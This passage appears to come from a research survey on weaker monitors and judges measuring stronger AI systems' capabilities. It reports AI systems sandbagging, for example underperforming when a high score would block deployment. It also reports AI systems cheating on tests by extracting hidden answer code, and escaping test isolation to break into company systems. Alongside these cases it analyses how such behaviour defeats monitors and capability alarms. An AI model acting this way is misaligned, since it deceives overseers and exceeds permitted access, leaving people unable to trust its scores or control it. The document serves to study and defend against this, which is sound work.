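Every judge trained on weaker models' answers did worse on the stronger models' answers, and Singh and colleagues conclude that such judges struggle with newer models. But the untrained judges lost almost as much, an average of 3.5 points across all three judges and training methods, compared with 3.6 for the trained ones. So most of the drop seems to come from the stronger models' answers being harder to grade, not from the judges' training being out of date.

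One likely reason is that the test included only problems the model had solved in some attempts and failed in others, so stronger models were presumably tested on harder problems.

Retraining on the stronger models' answers helped by about 4 points on average, which is small compared with what the judge had already gained from training on the weaker models' answers. That earlier training raised Ministral-8B from 29.1% to 54.9% on the stronger models' answers, most of the improvement it got from training on the stronger models themselves. This is encouraging for anyone who hopes to use a judge on a system more capable than those it learned from.

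Judges usually had more difficulty with new problems than with new models. After the combined training on stronger models' answers, the largest judge was right on 81% of new answers to problems from its training, but 71% of answers to problems it had not seen. A judge trained on a problem may have learned the solution, which gives it something like an answer key. An examiner who has to keep writing new questions to avoid memorised answers will lose this advantage.

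The study covers only a moderate range of capability, from 25% to 45% of problems solved. All the models answered directly, without long reasoning beforehand.

### Looking at how a system solved a task

A judge may be able to compare models without deciding whether their answers are correct. In *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation*, the judges read transcripts of only correct solutions to easy items, including the models' reasoning and tool use, and had to say which of two models was more capable.

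The researchers grouped models by the half-year in which they appeared. They used seven or eight models of known ability from the older group as references to measure the eight models that followed. An item counted as easy if the three best reference models had all solved it. The judge, one of these three, compared each new model with each reference model on up to 100 easy items. The researchers used item response theory to derive the new models' true abilities from the harder items, which the judge never saw.

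To turn the verdicts into an ability estimate, the researchers first had the judge compare the reference models with each other. Suppose that it prefers one model to another in w of n comparisons. The logarithm of the odds, with 1 added to each side to avoid infinite values, is

ℓ = ln((w + 1) / (n − w + 1)).

Since the abilities of the reference models are known, the researchers could calculate k, the amount by which ℓ rises for each unit of difference in ability. A larger k means that the judge is better at recognising the more capable model. The estimate for a new model is then

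ability = reference model's ability + ℓ / k.

For example, if the judge prefers the new model to a reference model of ability 0.5 in 74 of 100 comparisons, ℓ is ln(75/27), or about 1.02. If k is 0.8, the new model's estimated ability is 0.5 + 1.02/0.8, or about 1.8. The researchers averaged such estimates over all the reference models and benchmarks, giving more weight to benchmarks on which the judge had been more reliable. They also pulled each estimate towards the average of the reference models, which lowers the estimate for a new model that beats them all.

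The test covered 16 models from late 2025 and early 2026, in science, mathematics, coding and cybersecurity. Assuming that every new model had the average ability of the old ones produced a mean squared error of 1.37. Pairwise judging reduced this to 0.26, which cut the typical error from about 1.2 ability units to about 0.5. Absolute scoring had a mean squared error of 1.01. A formula based on simple features such as length and word choice had one of 0.86, so the pairwise judges were picking up more than how much a model wrote.

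The improvement was statistically clear only in coding and cybersecurity, where the models carry out long sequences of actions. In those two fields and in science, hiding the models' reasoning roughly tripled or quadrupled the error. This is a problem for measuring commercial models, whose makers usually keep the reasoning secret. Even so, the judges beat the simple average for all six closed models the researchers tested on coding, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5. The more accurate method cost $55 to $105 for each half-year's models, compared with $2 to $7 for absolute scoring.

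One comparison shows both why pairwise judging works and why it might fail. Two models correctly answered a physics question about the possible energies of a spinning particle. The weaker model recalled the key fact, calling it "classic", and the stronger one derived it. In absolute scoring, the judge gave both answers a 6, but in pairwise comparison it picked the stronger model whichever answer came first. However, the derivation gave the sum of two squares as 1 instead of 2, and the judge missed this mistake every time. It was right about which model was more capable, but it based that judgment on the presence of a derivation.

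Some of the weaker models still failed easy items in the main test, so a second analysis used only items that every model had solved. Pairwise judging then had about half the error of the simple average, compared with about a fifth in the main test. In science it did slightly worse than the simple average. So the method loses much of its advantage when every model solves the items, which is when it is most needed, although it still worked well in coding.

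For models more capable than any reference model, the error of pairwise judging did not grow as the gap widened, whereas the error of every other method did. This is the most encouraging result for weak monitors, but the gaps were modest. By the study's overall estimates, none of the 16 models was more than about 0.9 units above the best reference model in its field. In the basic form of item response theory, a lead of that size raises the chance of success on an item from 50% to about 71%. The result doesn't show that a judge could measure a system five units above its own level.

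### The arrival of reasoning models

The method failed badly in an earlier period, early 2025, when open models appeared that worked through a problem at length before answering. The judge for mathematics was Llama 3.3, a model from late 2024 without this ability, and the researchers had calibrated it on other models from the same half-year. It underestimated all five new reasoning models by 2.1 to 3.0 ability units. The mean squared error was 6.20 for the reasoning models and 0.24 for the three ordinary models of the same period.

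An error of this size made the judge less accurate than simply assuming that the new models were as good as the average older model. Across all eight new models, the judge's squared error was 3.97, compared with 3.41 for that assumption. The judge's estimates put the reasoning models at about the level of ordinary models from the previous half-year, but every reasoning model was better than the best of those ordinary models.

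The gap in capability might explain part of the failure, since the reasoning models were also further ahead than most new models. But it can't explain all of it, because the judge placed two of the five more than two units too low even though they were only about 0.8 units above the best older model. Pairwise judging later worked well across gaps of that size.

In science, the researchers used reference models from one period to estimate models from one or two periods earlier or later. Estimates were worse two periods away than one, but older, weaker models were as hard to place as newer, stronger ones. This also suggests that the judge's difficulty comes more from being unfamiliar with a model than from being weaker than it.

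This makes sense because the judge observes only signs of ability, such as a careful derivation, and the calibration records in k how well those signs matched ability among the older models. The calculation still works if a better model shows the same signs more strongly, but the signs may mean something else if the model reaches its results in a different way. For example, a reasoning model's transcript is full of false starts and revisions, which might have indicated confusion in an older model.

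The study doesn't establish that this is what misled the judge. Hiding the reasoning reduced the squared error only from 6.20 to 3.37, a difference that could be due to chance, so the finished answers must have misled it as well. In science, the method still did better than the simple average in the same half-year. The tests in coding and cybersecurity, the fields with the best results, began only in late 2025, so those fields never went through this change.

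More data wouldn't necessarily have helped. In some cases, including mathematics in early 2026, the estimates got worse as the judge compared more items, because it kept making the same kind of mistake. Averaging removes random errors but not a shared bias, and using several judges helps only to the extent that they make different mistakes. A panel of three judges reduced the error in mathematics in early 2025 from 3.97 to 2.75, which was still far too large.

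Suppose people in late 2024 had used this method to set an alarm that would trigger at a mathematics ability of 0, well above that of the best model at the time. All five reasoning models exceeded that threshold, but the alarm would not have gone off because the judge would have placed every one of them below it.

A safety margin wouldn't have solved the problem either. To allow for an underestimate of 3 units, the alarm would have had to go off at −3. All eight older models were above that level, so it would have been ringing already. Nobody in late 2024 would have known to choose such a large margin, because tests on the older models could only show how well the judge handled models like them.

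The judge might be more useful if it assessed separately how capable the new model appears to be and whether it resembles the models used for calibration. The second question can be easier to answer. In early 2025, the formula based on length and word choice missed the new models' mathematical ability by roughly 24 units, on a scale where all the models from 2023 to 2026 span about six. The error made the estimate useless as a measurement, but it was too large to mistake for a normal result. A monitor that found such a mismatch could report that its calibration no longer applied and raise an alarm by default until people had tested the new model on harder tasks with known answers.

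## Whether the examined system tries, and whether it can reach the scorer

A chess referee program can apply every rule correctly and still report a misleading result, because it can't detect whether a player lost on purpose or got the moves from someone else. Capability scores can mislead in the same way. Whether the scorer is a perfect checker or a weak judge, the score is a reliable measure of capability only if the examined system showed what it can do and the score reflects only how well it did the task.

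### Why a capable system may score low

An examiner can cause a low score by eliciting a system's abilities poorly. *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (2026) cites forecasting work in which Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 33% of the programming tasks in the SWE-bench Verified benchmark with little elicitation and 62.2% with a lot. According to the same paper, METR spent two to three engineer-weeks adjusting the software around two of the models in its time-horizon study and did less for the others. Some of the difference between two models' scores may therefore come from how much work engineers did on each.

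*Improving Environment-Agnostic Agents* (2026) describes an agent that played the puzzle games in the ARC-AGI-3 test. The agent scored higher after a small change to the software around it, which prompted it to stop and report difficulties before continuing. The model and its reasoning setting stayed the same, but the agent also did more computation, which may explain the improvement.

*Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (2026) distinguishes sandbagging, which is deliberate, from ordinary failure and from refusing a task on safety grounds. A model can sandbag because developers trained it to, or because of objectives it picked up in training. Open refusals are easier to handle because a monitor can count them separately from wrong answers.

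Evaluation awareness is a system's recognition that it is being tested. It matters when the system treats tests differently from real work, for example because it has learned to be more cautious during tests. Awareness doesn't lower a score by itself. Students who know they are sitting an exam, for instance, usually try harder.

Suppose a system can solve 70 of 100 cybersecurity tasks, and an alarm goes off at a score of 50. Each of these causes can keep the alarm silent:

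| Cause | What happens | Score with the alarm at 50 | Score with the alarm at 35 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poor elicitation | The test software cuts off long attempts | 40, silent | 40, rings |
| Sandbagging | The system knows the threshold and stays below it | 45, silent | 30, silent |
| Evaluation awareness | The system recognises 30 of the tasks it could solve as tests and declines to attack | 40, silent | 40, rings |

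Every score in the table is a correct but loose lower bound on the system's capability, and more tasks wouldn't tighten the bound. With 10,000 tasks of the same kind instead of 100, the margin of error around a score of 40% would shrink from about 10 percentage points to 1, but the estimate would still be 30 points too low.

Lowering the threshold works against poor elicitation because the gap between the system's score and its capability doesn't depend on where the threshold is. A sandbagging system that learns of the new threshold can aim lower. Evaluation awareness can make the new threshold fail later. If the next version recognises 45 of the 70 tasks as tests, it will score 25, and the alarm again won't go off even though the system is no less capable.

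### How well models recognise tests

Models are fairly good at telling tests from real use when someone asks them. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) showed 12 models a set of transcripts, 413 from tests and 333 from real use. They asked up to five questions about each transcript, choosing the questions that worked best for each model. The probability that a model rated a random test transcript as more test-like than a random real one ranged from 0.76 to 0.89, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect recognition. The newest model from each of three companies did better than that company's older ones.

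These figures depend on details of the method. Using the same questions for every model lowered the results by up to 0.08. The models tended to rate real conversations with Claude models as less test-like than those with GPT or Gemini models, so the mix of transcripts can change which model seems most aware.

Recognising a test when asked is different from thinking about it unprompted. In September 2025, Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, and OpenAI reported on an experimental training run from the development of OpenAI's o3. The training rewarded the model for capability and included no alignment tests. Yet the share of alignment tests in which the model wrote in its reasoning that it was probably being tested for alignment rose from 2% to 20.6%.

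In March 2026, OpenAI added that this kind of awareness had stayed at zero on capability tests, but that broader reasoning about how a task might be graded or who might be watching had increased on both alignment and capability tests. The broader reasoning probably matters more for measuring capability, since a system that thinks about its grader may look for ways to influence the grade.

In one test, which closely resembled a capability alarm, the model was told that scoring above a threshold would prevent its deployment. It underperformed in 1.7% of samples at the end of capability training and in 10.8% by the time OpenAI deployed it. During capability training, reasoning about being evaluated increased when a high score would block deployment, but not when a low score would. A high score on a real alarm also has unwelcome consequences, so a system that knows about the alarm may have a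 reason to stay below its threshold.

The evidence on whether awareness of being tested changes a model's behaviour is mixed. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) reviews experiments that inserted statements about being tested into a model's reasoning or removed them. This changed how often models acted covertly in Apollo and OpenAI's experiments, but it had little or no effect on the answers in experiments by Knecht and colleagues on reasoning models with public weights. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding that recognising a test, acting on that recognition and controlling it are separate abilities. Bengio, Clare and colleagues warned in the *International AI Safety Report* (October 2025) that most of the evidence of models misleading evaluators came from laboratory settings and might not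 carry over to real use.

A monitor can't reliably tell whether a model recognizes a test by searching its written reasoning for mentions of tests. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) found such mentions extremely rare and considered it likely that models are sometimes aware of a test without writing it down. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) applied a linear probe, a simple formula that classifies a model's internal activity, to six models. In all six, the probe distinguished test prompts from real ones better than chance.

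An evaluator who suspects that a model's awareness of being tested has affected a result can decline to report it. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* reports that one outside evaluator did this for an alignment assessment because the model seemed to recognise the test. For a capability alarm, withholding a low score would be safer than publishing it, as long as people treat the missing result as a reason for caution.

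### Looking for signs of sandbagging

A very simple program can catch the crudest kind of sandbagging, in which a system scores well below chance. Neuropsychologists use a similar check for patients who may be faking an impairment. On 100 questions with four options each, someone who knows nothing will get about 25 right and has only about a 1% chance of getting 15 or fewer. A patient who gets 5 right almost certainly knows many of the answers and is avoiding them.

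*Below-Chance Blindness* (2026) tried this check on small language models that researchers had told to underperform. The models favoured certain positions in the list of options rather than avoiding the right answers. In the follow-up study, *Option-Order Randomisation Reveals a Distributional Position Attractor in Prompted Sandbagging* (2026), one of these models chose option E or F for 58% of the questions. A program could detect this too by counting how often the model chose each position, and shuffling the options would show whether the model was responding to their position or their content. Both signs come from clumsy underperformance, so their absence is only weak evidence that a more capable system is trying.

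The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tested more thorough methods with researchers from FAR.AI and Anthropic. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes a game between two teams of three or four people. The red team prepared five models, and the blue team had to identify which ones were sandbagging. The red team had trained two of the models to underperform on some tests unless the prompt contained a password. Using the password could confirm that a model was at least 10 percentage points better than it appeared on one of the tests. The other three models were benign, but the red team gave two of them harmless quirks, such as switching languages, to make them look suspicious.

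In the first phase, the blue team had 160 person-hours to read transcripts, try different prompts and examine the models' internal activity. It classified only one of the five models correctly, a sandbagging model. It suspected all three benign models and concluded that the other sandbagging model was the only one fit to deploy. In the second phase, it had 80 more person-hours and could also train the models. It classified two of the five correctly, slightly fewer than the 2.5 expected from coin tosses. The team had done better in an earlier trial with simpler models, catching one of two sandbagging models and clearing all three benign ones.

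Reading transcripts failed because the red team had trained the sandbagging models to imitate a weaker model, so their mistakes looked ordinary. An AI agent that helped review transcripts also wrongly suspected deception, taking one benign model's score of almost exactly 50% as a possible attempt to look neither too weak nor too strong. Prompting was just as misleading, because some prompts raised benign models' scores more than those of a sandbagging model.

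Linear probes trained to distinguish honest from dishonest statements did better. Their readings were clearly raised for the sandbagging model that the blue team wanted to deploy. But the probes also reacted to harmless quirks such as double negatives, and the team didn't trust them enough to act on the readings.

The blue team's most effective method was to train the examined model on a single transcript of a stronger model solving a task. This fully restored the performance of both sandbagging models on the tests where they had been holding back, although for one of them the researchers established this only after the game. The training sometimes improved benign models too. One gained 10 percentage points on difficult science questions, which kept the team wrongly convinced that it was sandbagging.

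Those gains are false alarms when the goal is to detect sandbagging, but they are much less of a problem when the goal is to measure capability. A higher score is a better lower bound on capability whether the model had been holding back or just hadn't understood the format. Taylor and colleagues therefore recommend training to remove possible sandbagging instead of relying on detection.

Training can also add skill that wasn't there before. It raised one sandbagging model's score on hacking challenges by about 35 percentage points, whereas the password had raised it by only 13. Many models learned to play noughts and crosses almost perfectly, but their opponent always made the same replies, so they could win by copying the demonstration. An examiner therefore has to test the trained model on tasks it can't solve by copying.

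### What the game implies for a weaker monitor

The blue team's only trusted model for comparison was a weak one, and it often misled the team. It was very good at noughts and crosses, so more capable benign models looked as though they were losing on purpose. It also responded to different prompts than the other models did, so the team couldn't use it to judge how much improvement was normal. One benign model was a copy of the trusted model with extra layers that did nothing. Because it appeared to be larger, the team expected it to perform better and put the chance that it was sandbagging at 95%. A monitor that judges what a system should be able to do by comparing it with a familiar weaker model can make the same mistakes.

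The method that worked needed demonstrations from a stronger model, which may not exist at the frontier. People can write demonstrations for tasks they can do themselves. For tasks that a checker can grade, they can use reinforcement learning, which rewards the model's own successful attempts. But a system that consistently underperforms during this training might never produce a success to reward.

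Training on easier tasks in the hope that the improvement carries over is less reliable. It worked for the model that underperformed on many kinds of test, but not for the one that underperformed only on hacking challenges. This is discouraging for measuring dangerous capabilities, because a model might underperform only on the few tests that people care about most.

The game doesn't show how often any method would work in practice, since it involved only ten models across both rounds and a single blue team. The red team had also trained the models to sandbag, so the models didn't have to reason about when to underperform. A system that had to work this out for itself might reveal its plan in its written reasoning, but it might also adapt when evaluators tried to draw out its abilities.

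### When cheating decides the score

When a system underperforms, its score is still a correct lower bound on its capability. Cheating makes scores too high, so the score may not give even that bound.

In June 2026, METR tried to measure the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, the length of task that the model completes half the time. METR (2026) defines cheating as improving the score by exploiting flaws in the test environment or using forbidden strategies, instead of solving the task as intended. In one case, the model extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. METR detected more cheating than in any other public model it had tested with its standard software. The result depended almost entirely on how METR counted these attempts:

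| Treatment of detected cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave those attempts out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | Over 270 hours | Beyond the reliable range of the tests |

METR normally counts cheating as failure. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* points out that this method would put GPT-5.6 Sol at about the level of Claude Opus 4.6. The 270-hour estimate, by contrast, is nearly seven weeks of full-time work. An alarm set at 40 hours, or one working week, would go off under the other two methods but not under METR's normal one.

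A smaller example shows why statistics can't determine which number is right. Suppose a system attempts 20 long tasks. It solves 6 honestly, fails 4 honestly and cheats on 10. Its success rate is 30% if cheating counts as failure, 80% if it counts as success, and 60% if the examiner excludes those attempts. The horizon is set at a 50% success rate, so these tasks lie beyond it if cheating counts as failure and within it otherwise.

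The examiner wants to know how many of those 10 tasks the system would have solved if it couldn't cheat. The results give no information about this number, which could be anything from 0 to 10. Running 2,000 tasks instead of 20 would make the three percentages more precise but would not reduce the differences between them.

Each method fills in the missing results with an assumption. Counting cheating as failure assumes that the system couldn't have solved any of those tasks honestly. Leaving the cheating attempts out assumes that they resemble the remaining ones, which would be wrong if the system cheats mostly when it is stuck or mostly on tasks where cheating is easy. In METR's case, leaving out the cheating attempts also removed all the data for several of the most informative long tasks. The confidence intervals cover only the random error within each method, not the possibility that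 its assumption is wrong.

Counting cheating as success changes what a test measures. Breaking into the test environment is evidence of hacking skill, which may be what the examiner fears, but it doesn't show that the system could complete a software project that would take a person seven weeks.

Even 11.3 hours isn't a secure lower bound, because any cheating that METR missed would have counted as success. METR considered none of the three values a robust measurement. It still concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol was not far beyond other leading models, but it relied on other test scores from OpenAI and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities, evidence unavailable to a monitor that only counts successes.

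### How common the problem is

Systems other than GPT-5.6 Sol also cheat. *CheatBench* (2026), a test that gives AI agents opportunities to cheat, found cheating common among current agents. *Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report* (2026) says that all four of the agent tests used on the Laguna models were open to some cheating. An agent could find solutions in the leftover history of a programming project or by searching the web. The Laguna developers removed the project histories before testing, then used an AI judge and human reviewers to look for any remaining cheating.

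A score can be misleading even if the system breaks no rules. *Do Agent Benchmarks Measure Capability?* (2026) gives the example of an ordinary web search, which may be allowed but can turn up the answer to a problem the agent was supposed to solve. Conversely, an exposed answer file doesn't affect the score if the agent never uses it. To interpret a score, an examiner therefore needs to know how the system got its answer, not only whether it followed the rules.

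Better elicitation may also encourage cheating. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* found that models exploited flaws in their tasks slightly more often when they used more reasoning effort, though the effect varied a lot between models. Giving an agent more tools and time is the natural way to tighten the lower bound on its capability, but also gives it more ways to reach the scorer.

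In the most serious known case, in July 2026, models in OpenAI's internal cybersecurity tests got past their isolation and broke into systems belonging to OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models (OpenAI, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead*, 2026). Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt concluded in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (METR, 2026) that the models seemed to have attacked Hugging Face mainly to understand how the scorer worked, not to steal answers.

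### What a simple monitor can do about it

A simple monitor can apply parts of the main safeguards by fixed rules. Other parts call for people or systems with more skill than the monitor has:

| Safeguard | What a simple monitor can do alone | What needs a more capable helper |
|---|---|---|
| Isolation | Run tasks without internet access and score the answers on a separate machine | Finding flaws in the isolation before the examined system does |
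| Hidden items | Draw fresh tasks at random, keep the answers elsewhere and include some impossible tasks | Writing new tasks that resemble real work |
| Repeated measurement | Shuffle options, repeat tasks and try a fixed list of prompts and tools | Inventing better set-ups and providing demonstrations for training |
| Transcript review | Search for known forbidden actions and check whether protected files have changed | Recognising a new way of cheating or a deliberate mistake |

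Isolation is easiest when the examined system only has to submit an answer. The factoring program, for example, can receive two numbers and multiply them without giving the system access to anything else. An agent that has to write software or attack a test server needs a working computer, and people have to secure each tool it gets. The monitor can follow the isolation rules exactly, but it can't determine whether those rules are good enough, and the July incident showed that a leading AI company's rules were not.

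Impossible tasks can expose cheating even when the monitor can't tell how the system cheated. If 10 out of 100 tasks have no solution and the system passes 4 of them, something is wrong with the scoring, and the monitor can withhold the result. This works only if the tasks are known to be impossible. Passing none of them doesn't rule out cheating, since the system might recognise those tasks or cheat only on others. *CheatBench* similarly warns that a low score shows only that an agent didn't take the opportunities the researchers had planted.

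Repeated measurement helps against poor elicitation. A monitor can test a system with 20 different prompts and keep the highest score, which is the most informative lower bound on the system's capability. But the highest of 20 scores is partly luck. If the system's true success rate were 40% with every prompt and each test had 100 fresh tasks, the best score would average about 49%. The monitor should therefore choose the best prompt on one set of tasks and measure the system with that prompt on a new set. Repetition helps against sandbagging only if the system behaves differently from one attempt to the next. A system that always holds back by the same amount will produce consistent scores, which can make the result look more trustworthy than it is.

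Transcript review has become common because success rates alone leave out so much. AISI's *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts* explains that AISI supplements its own results with transcript review, partly to guard against problems that would undermine its claims about capability.

Language models can do much of the work of reading run records for cheating. *Open-Endedness Bench* (2026) compared an AI judge with a test's own auditors, who had found cheating in 11 of 90 runs. The judge flagged 10 of the 11. With so few cases, the true detection rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 59% to nearly 100%. The judge missed a run in which the relevant script was never recorded. A more capable judge reading the same record would have missed it too, so complete logging matters as much as the choice of judge. A simple monitor can do the logging, as long as the examined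 system can't alter the logs.

*OWE-Bench* (2026), a test of long engineering tasks, used AI reviewers to read every attempt. People then checked each counted case of cheating against the agent's commands, the instructions and the grading program. A case counted only if the commands themselves showed what the agent was trying to do. The agent's written reasoning could support the finding but wasn't required, because the amount of reasoning visible varies greatly between models. The researchers left out 11 borderline cases, including one in which an agent briefly edited a local build script.

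With this procedure, a simpler monitor can benefit from a more capable reviewer without trusting it completely. When the reviewer reports that the system cheated, it can point to the command the system used, and the monitor or a person can check whether that command read a forbidden file or changed the grader. A report of no cheating can't be checked this way, so the monitor has to rely on the reviewer's skill and honesty. A reviewer capable enough to recognise unfamiliar cheating may be nearly as hard to check as the system it is reviewing.

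## Checking a monitor against known answers

The most direct way to check a monitor is to run it on items whose answers people already know. This shows how often the monitor accepts wrong answers and how often it rejects right ones. People can then use these two rates to correct the monitor's later scores, which is called calibration. Rogan and Gladen published this method in 1978 as a way to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test.

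### Correcting a score

Let s be the share of right answers that the judge accepts and f the share of wrong answers that it accepts. If the examined system is right on a share a of the items, the judge's pass rate will be

p = a × s + (1 − a) × f.

Solving for a gives the correction formula:

a = (p − f) / (s − f).

Suppose a judge accepts 96% of right answers and 75% of wrong ones. A system that is right 60% of the time passes 0.6 × 0.96 + 0.4 × 0.75, or 87.6%, of the time. One that is right 80% of the time passes 91.8% of the time, so a gap of 20 points shrinks to about 4. The correction recovers each system's true accuracy. For the weaker system, it gives (0.876 − 0.75) / (0.96 − 0.75) = 0.126 / 0.21 = 0.6.

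Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025) explain in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* that an uncorrected score is too high for weak systems and too low for very strong ones. This judge's uncorrected score is too high for systems with an accuracy below about 95%, which is almost every system.

### Judges that accept almost everything

These rates are realistic. Jain, Ahmed and colleagues (*Beyond Consensus*, 2025) had 14 language models write feedback on 366 faulty Python programs by high-school students. The same models then judged all the feedback, and people graded the feedback from six of the models. Most judges accepted more than 96% of the valid comments but rejected fewer than 25% of the invalid ones. The same models did both jobs, so the judges as a group were no weaker than the systems they graded, and a weaker judge might do worse.

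Overall accuracy hides this problem because only about 7.5% of the comments were invalid. A judge that accepts 96% of valid comments and rejects 25% of invalid ones would be right about 91% of the time, but a program that accepted every comment would be right 92.5% of the time. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) found a similar effect on MT-Bench, a set of comparisons between chatbot answers, where 85% agreement corresponds to only about 0.48 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

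The difference s − f, known as Youden's J, is a better guide. The example judge's J is 0.21. In Jain and colleagues' study, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro accepted only 83.8% of valid comments, the lowest share of any judge, but it rejected 53.5% of invalid ones. Its J was therefore about 0.37, which makes its scores easier to correct.

Jain and colleagues also tested a form of the correction. They used the human grades for some models to estimate every judge's error rates, then calculated the accuracy of the remaining models. With grades for five of the six models, their estimate for the sixth was off by an average of 1.2 percentage points. The six models were all between 86.5% and 95.4% accurate, so guessing that the sixth matched the average of the other five would have given an average error of only about 2.3 points.

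### Small errors in the rates

The formula divides by s − f, so an error in either rate can grow to nearly five times its size when the difference is 0.21. The table shows what happens to the two systems in the example if people use slightly wrong rates:

| Rates used in the correction | System that is right 60% of the time | System that is right 80% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Correct rates: s = 96%, f = 75% | 60% | 80% |
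| f too high: 78% | 53% | 77% |
| f too low: 72% | 65% | 83% |
| s too high: 99% | 53% | 70% |
| s too low: 93% | 70% | 93% |

Errors of three points are easy to make. If people estimate f from 100 wrong answers, the 95% margin of error is already about 8 points. Lee and colleagues give a formula that combines the sources of random error:

variance of a = [p(1 − p)/n + (1 − a)² f(1 − f)/m₀ + a² s(1 − s)/m₁] / (s − f)².

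Here n is the number of answers the judge scored, and m₀ and m₁ are the numbers of wrong and right answers in the calibration set. Running the judge on more answers reduces only the first term. With unlimited judged answers and a calibration set of 100 right and 100 wrong answers, the corrected score for the 80% system has a margin of about 17 points either way. If people instead graded 200 of the system's own answers without a judge, the margin would be about 5.5 points. The judge would need a calibration set of about 1,800 answers to match that.

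An alarm has to allow for the same uncertainty. *Noisy but Valid* (Feng, Shen and colleagues, 2026) shows how to do this when testing whether a model's failure rate is below a threshold. The same arithmetic works for a capability alarm that rings by default.

Suppose the threshold is a success rate of 60%, at which this judge passes 87.6% of answers. The judge scores 10,000 answers, and people have estimated its error rates from 100 right and 100 wrong answers. To keep the chance of wrongly silencing the alarm at about 5%, they have to lower the cut-off to a pass rate of 84.1%. That corresponds to a true success rate of 43%, so the alarm would usually stay on for a system that succeeds half the time. If they knew the error rates exactly, the cut-off would correspond to a success rate of 57%. If they used 200 trusted grades and no judge, the cut-off would be a success rate of about 54%.

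Feng and colleagues likewise found that using a judge improves on direct human grading only if the judge is accurate enough. They also found that all the practical methods they compared did worse than would be possible if the error rates were known exactly.

### Borrowing error rates from other systems

Calibration saves the most work if people can measure a judge's error rates once and reuse them. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used GPT-5.4 to judge whether comments by different reviewers of scientific papers were similar. On 164 pairs of comments with trusted labels, the model recognised 87% of the similar pairs and wrongly labelled 3% of the others as similar. The researchers used these rates to correct its results on 65,704 pairs. The difference between the two rates, s − f, is 0.84, so the correction magnifies an error in the rates by a factor of at most 1.2.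 The researchers acknowledge that the correction assumes the error rates are constant across all the pairs.

For capability measurement, the reused rates would come from older systems. Lee and colleagues show that the correction still works when the new system is right more or less often than the old ones, as long as the judge's verdict depends only on whether an answer is right. The new system's mistakes must therefore be as easy to spot as the old systems' mistakes, and its right answers as easy to recognise.

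A more capable system could break this condition in two ways. Its mistakes may be more convincing, so that the judge accepts 85% of them instead of 75%. A system that is right 60% of the time would then have a pass rate of 91.6%, which the correction with the old rates would turn into 79%. Alternatively, the judge may be unable to follow some of the new system's reasoning and accept only 90% of its right answers. A system that is right 80% of the time would then have a pass rate of 87%, which the correction would turn into 57%. The second error is more dangerous for an alarm because it underestimates the system's capability. A similar failure occurred in early 2025, when a judge calibrated on ordinary models underestimated the first reasoning models.

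*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) shows that reusing one set of error rates for two models can make a comparison much worse. It compares two small models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, on biology questions with known answers. Gemma was 4.8 points more accurate, but the raw scores from the judge, Mistral Large, put it 12.7 points behind. The judge could barely distinguish Gemma's right answers from its wrong ones (s − f was 0.09, compared with 0.38 for Qwen). Correcting both scores with a single set of error rates put Gemma 33 points behind, with a 95% confidence interval of 19 to 49 points, which excludes Gemma's actual lead.

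Fiedler recommends measuring s − f separately for each system before reusing any rates. A large difference between systems is a clear warning against reuse, but reuse can still be unsafe when the difference is small. In mathematics, he found no clear difference between the two models, and their accuracy was nearly identical, yet the shared correction put Gemma about 9 points behind. Measuring the difference also requires trusted grades for the new system's own answers, which people had hoped to avoid needing.

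### How many trusted grades a weaker judge can save

People can avoid relying on error rates measured elsewhere by grading a small random sample of the examined system's answers themselves. The judge scores that sample and a much larger one. People measure how far the judge's average on the small sample is above or below their own, then correct its average on the large sample by that amount. Statisticians call this method prediction-powered inference. The estimate is unbiased, or correct on average, however poor the judge is, but a better judge reduces the number of human grades needed for a given precision.

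Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024) proved in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* that no unbiased method can use a judge to reduce the number of trusted grades needed by more than half, even if the judge scores an unlimited number of answers. The result assumes that the judge's verdicts are right at least half the time, but no more often than the examined system's answers.

The reason is the correlation between the judge's verdict and the true grade, counting each as 1 for right and 0 for wrong. If this correlation is ρ, the verdicts account for a share ρ² of the variation in the true grades. Unlimited verdicts can remove the uncertainty from that share, but people have to resolve the rest by grading. Each trusted grade is therefore worth at most

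1 / (1 − ρ²)

grades without a judge. Dorner and colleagues prove that no unbiased method can beat this figure. They also prove that ρ² is at most one half when the judge is no more accurate than the system, which limits the factor to 2.

The saving is usually smaller. Suppose every question has two options, the examined system is right 90% of the time and the judge 80%, and their errors are independent. The judge answers each question itself and accepts the system's answer if the two match.

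1. The two agree when both are right (0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72) or both are wrong (0.1 × 0.2 = 0.02), so the pass rate is 74%.
2. The covariance between verdict and true grade is 0.72 − 0.9 × 0.74 = 0.054.
3. The standard deviations are √(0.9 × 0.1) = 0.30 for the true grade and √(0.74 × 0.26) ≈ 0.44 for the verdict.
4. The correlation is 0.054 / (0.30 × 0.44), or about 0.41.
5. The saving is a factor of 1 / (1 − 0.41²), or about 1.2.

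With this judge's help, 1,000 trusted grades are about as useful as 1,200 without it, a small gain given that the judge is right 80% of the time.

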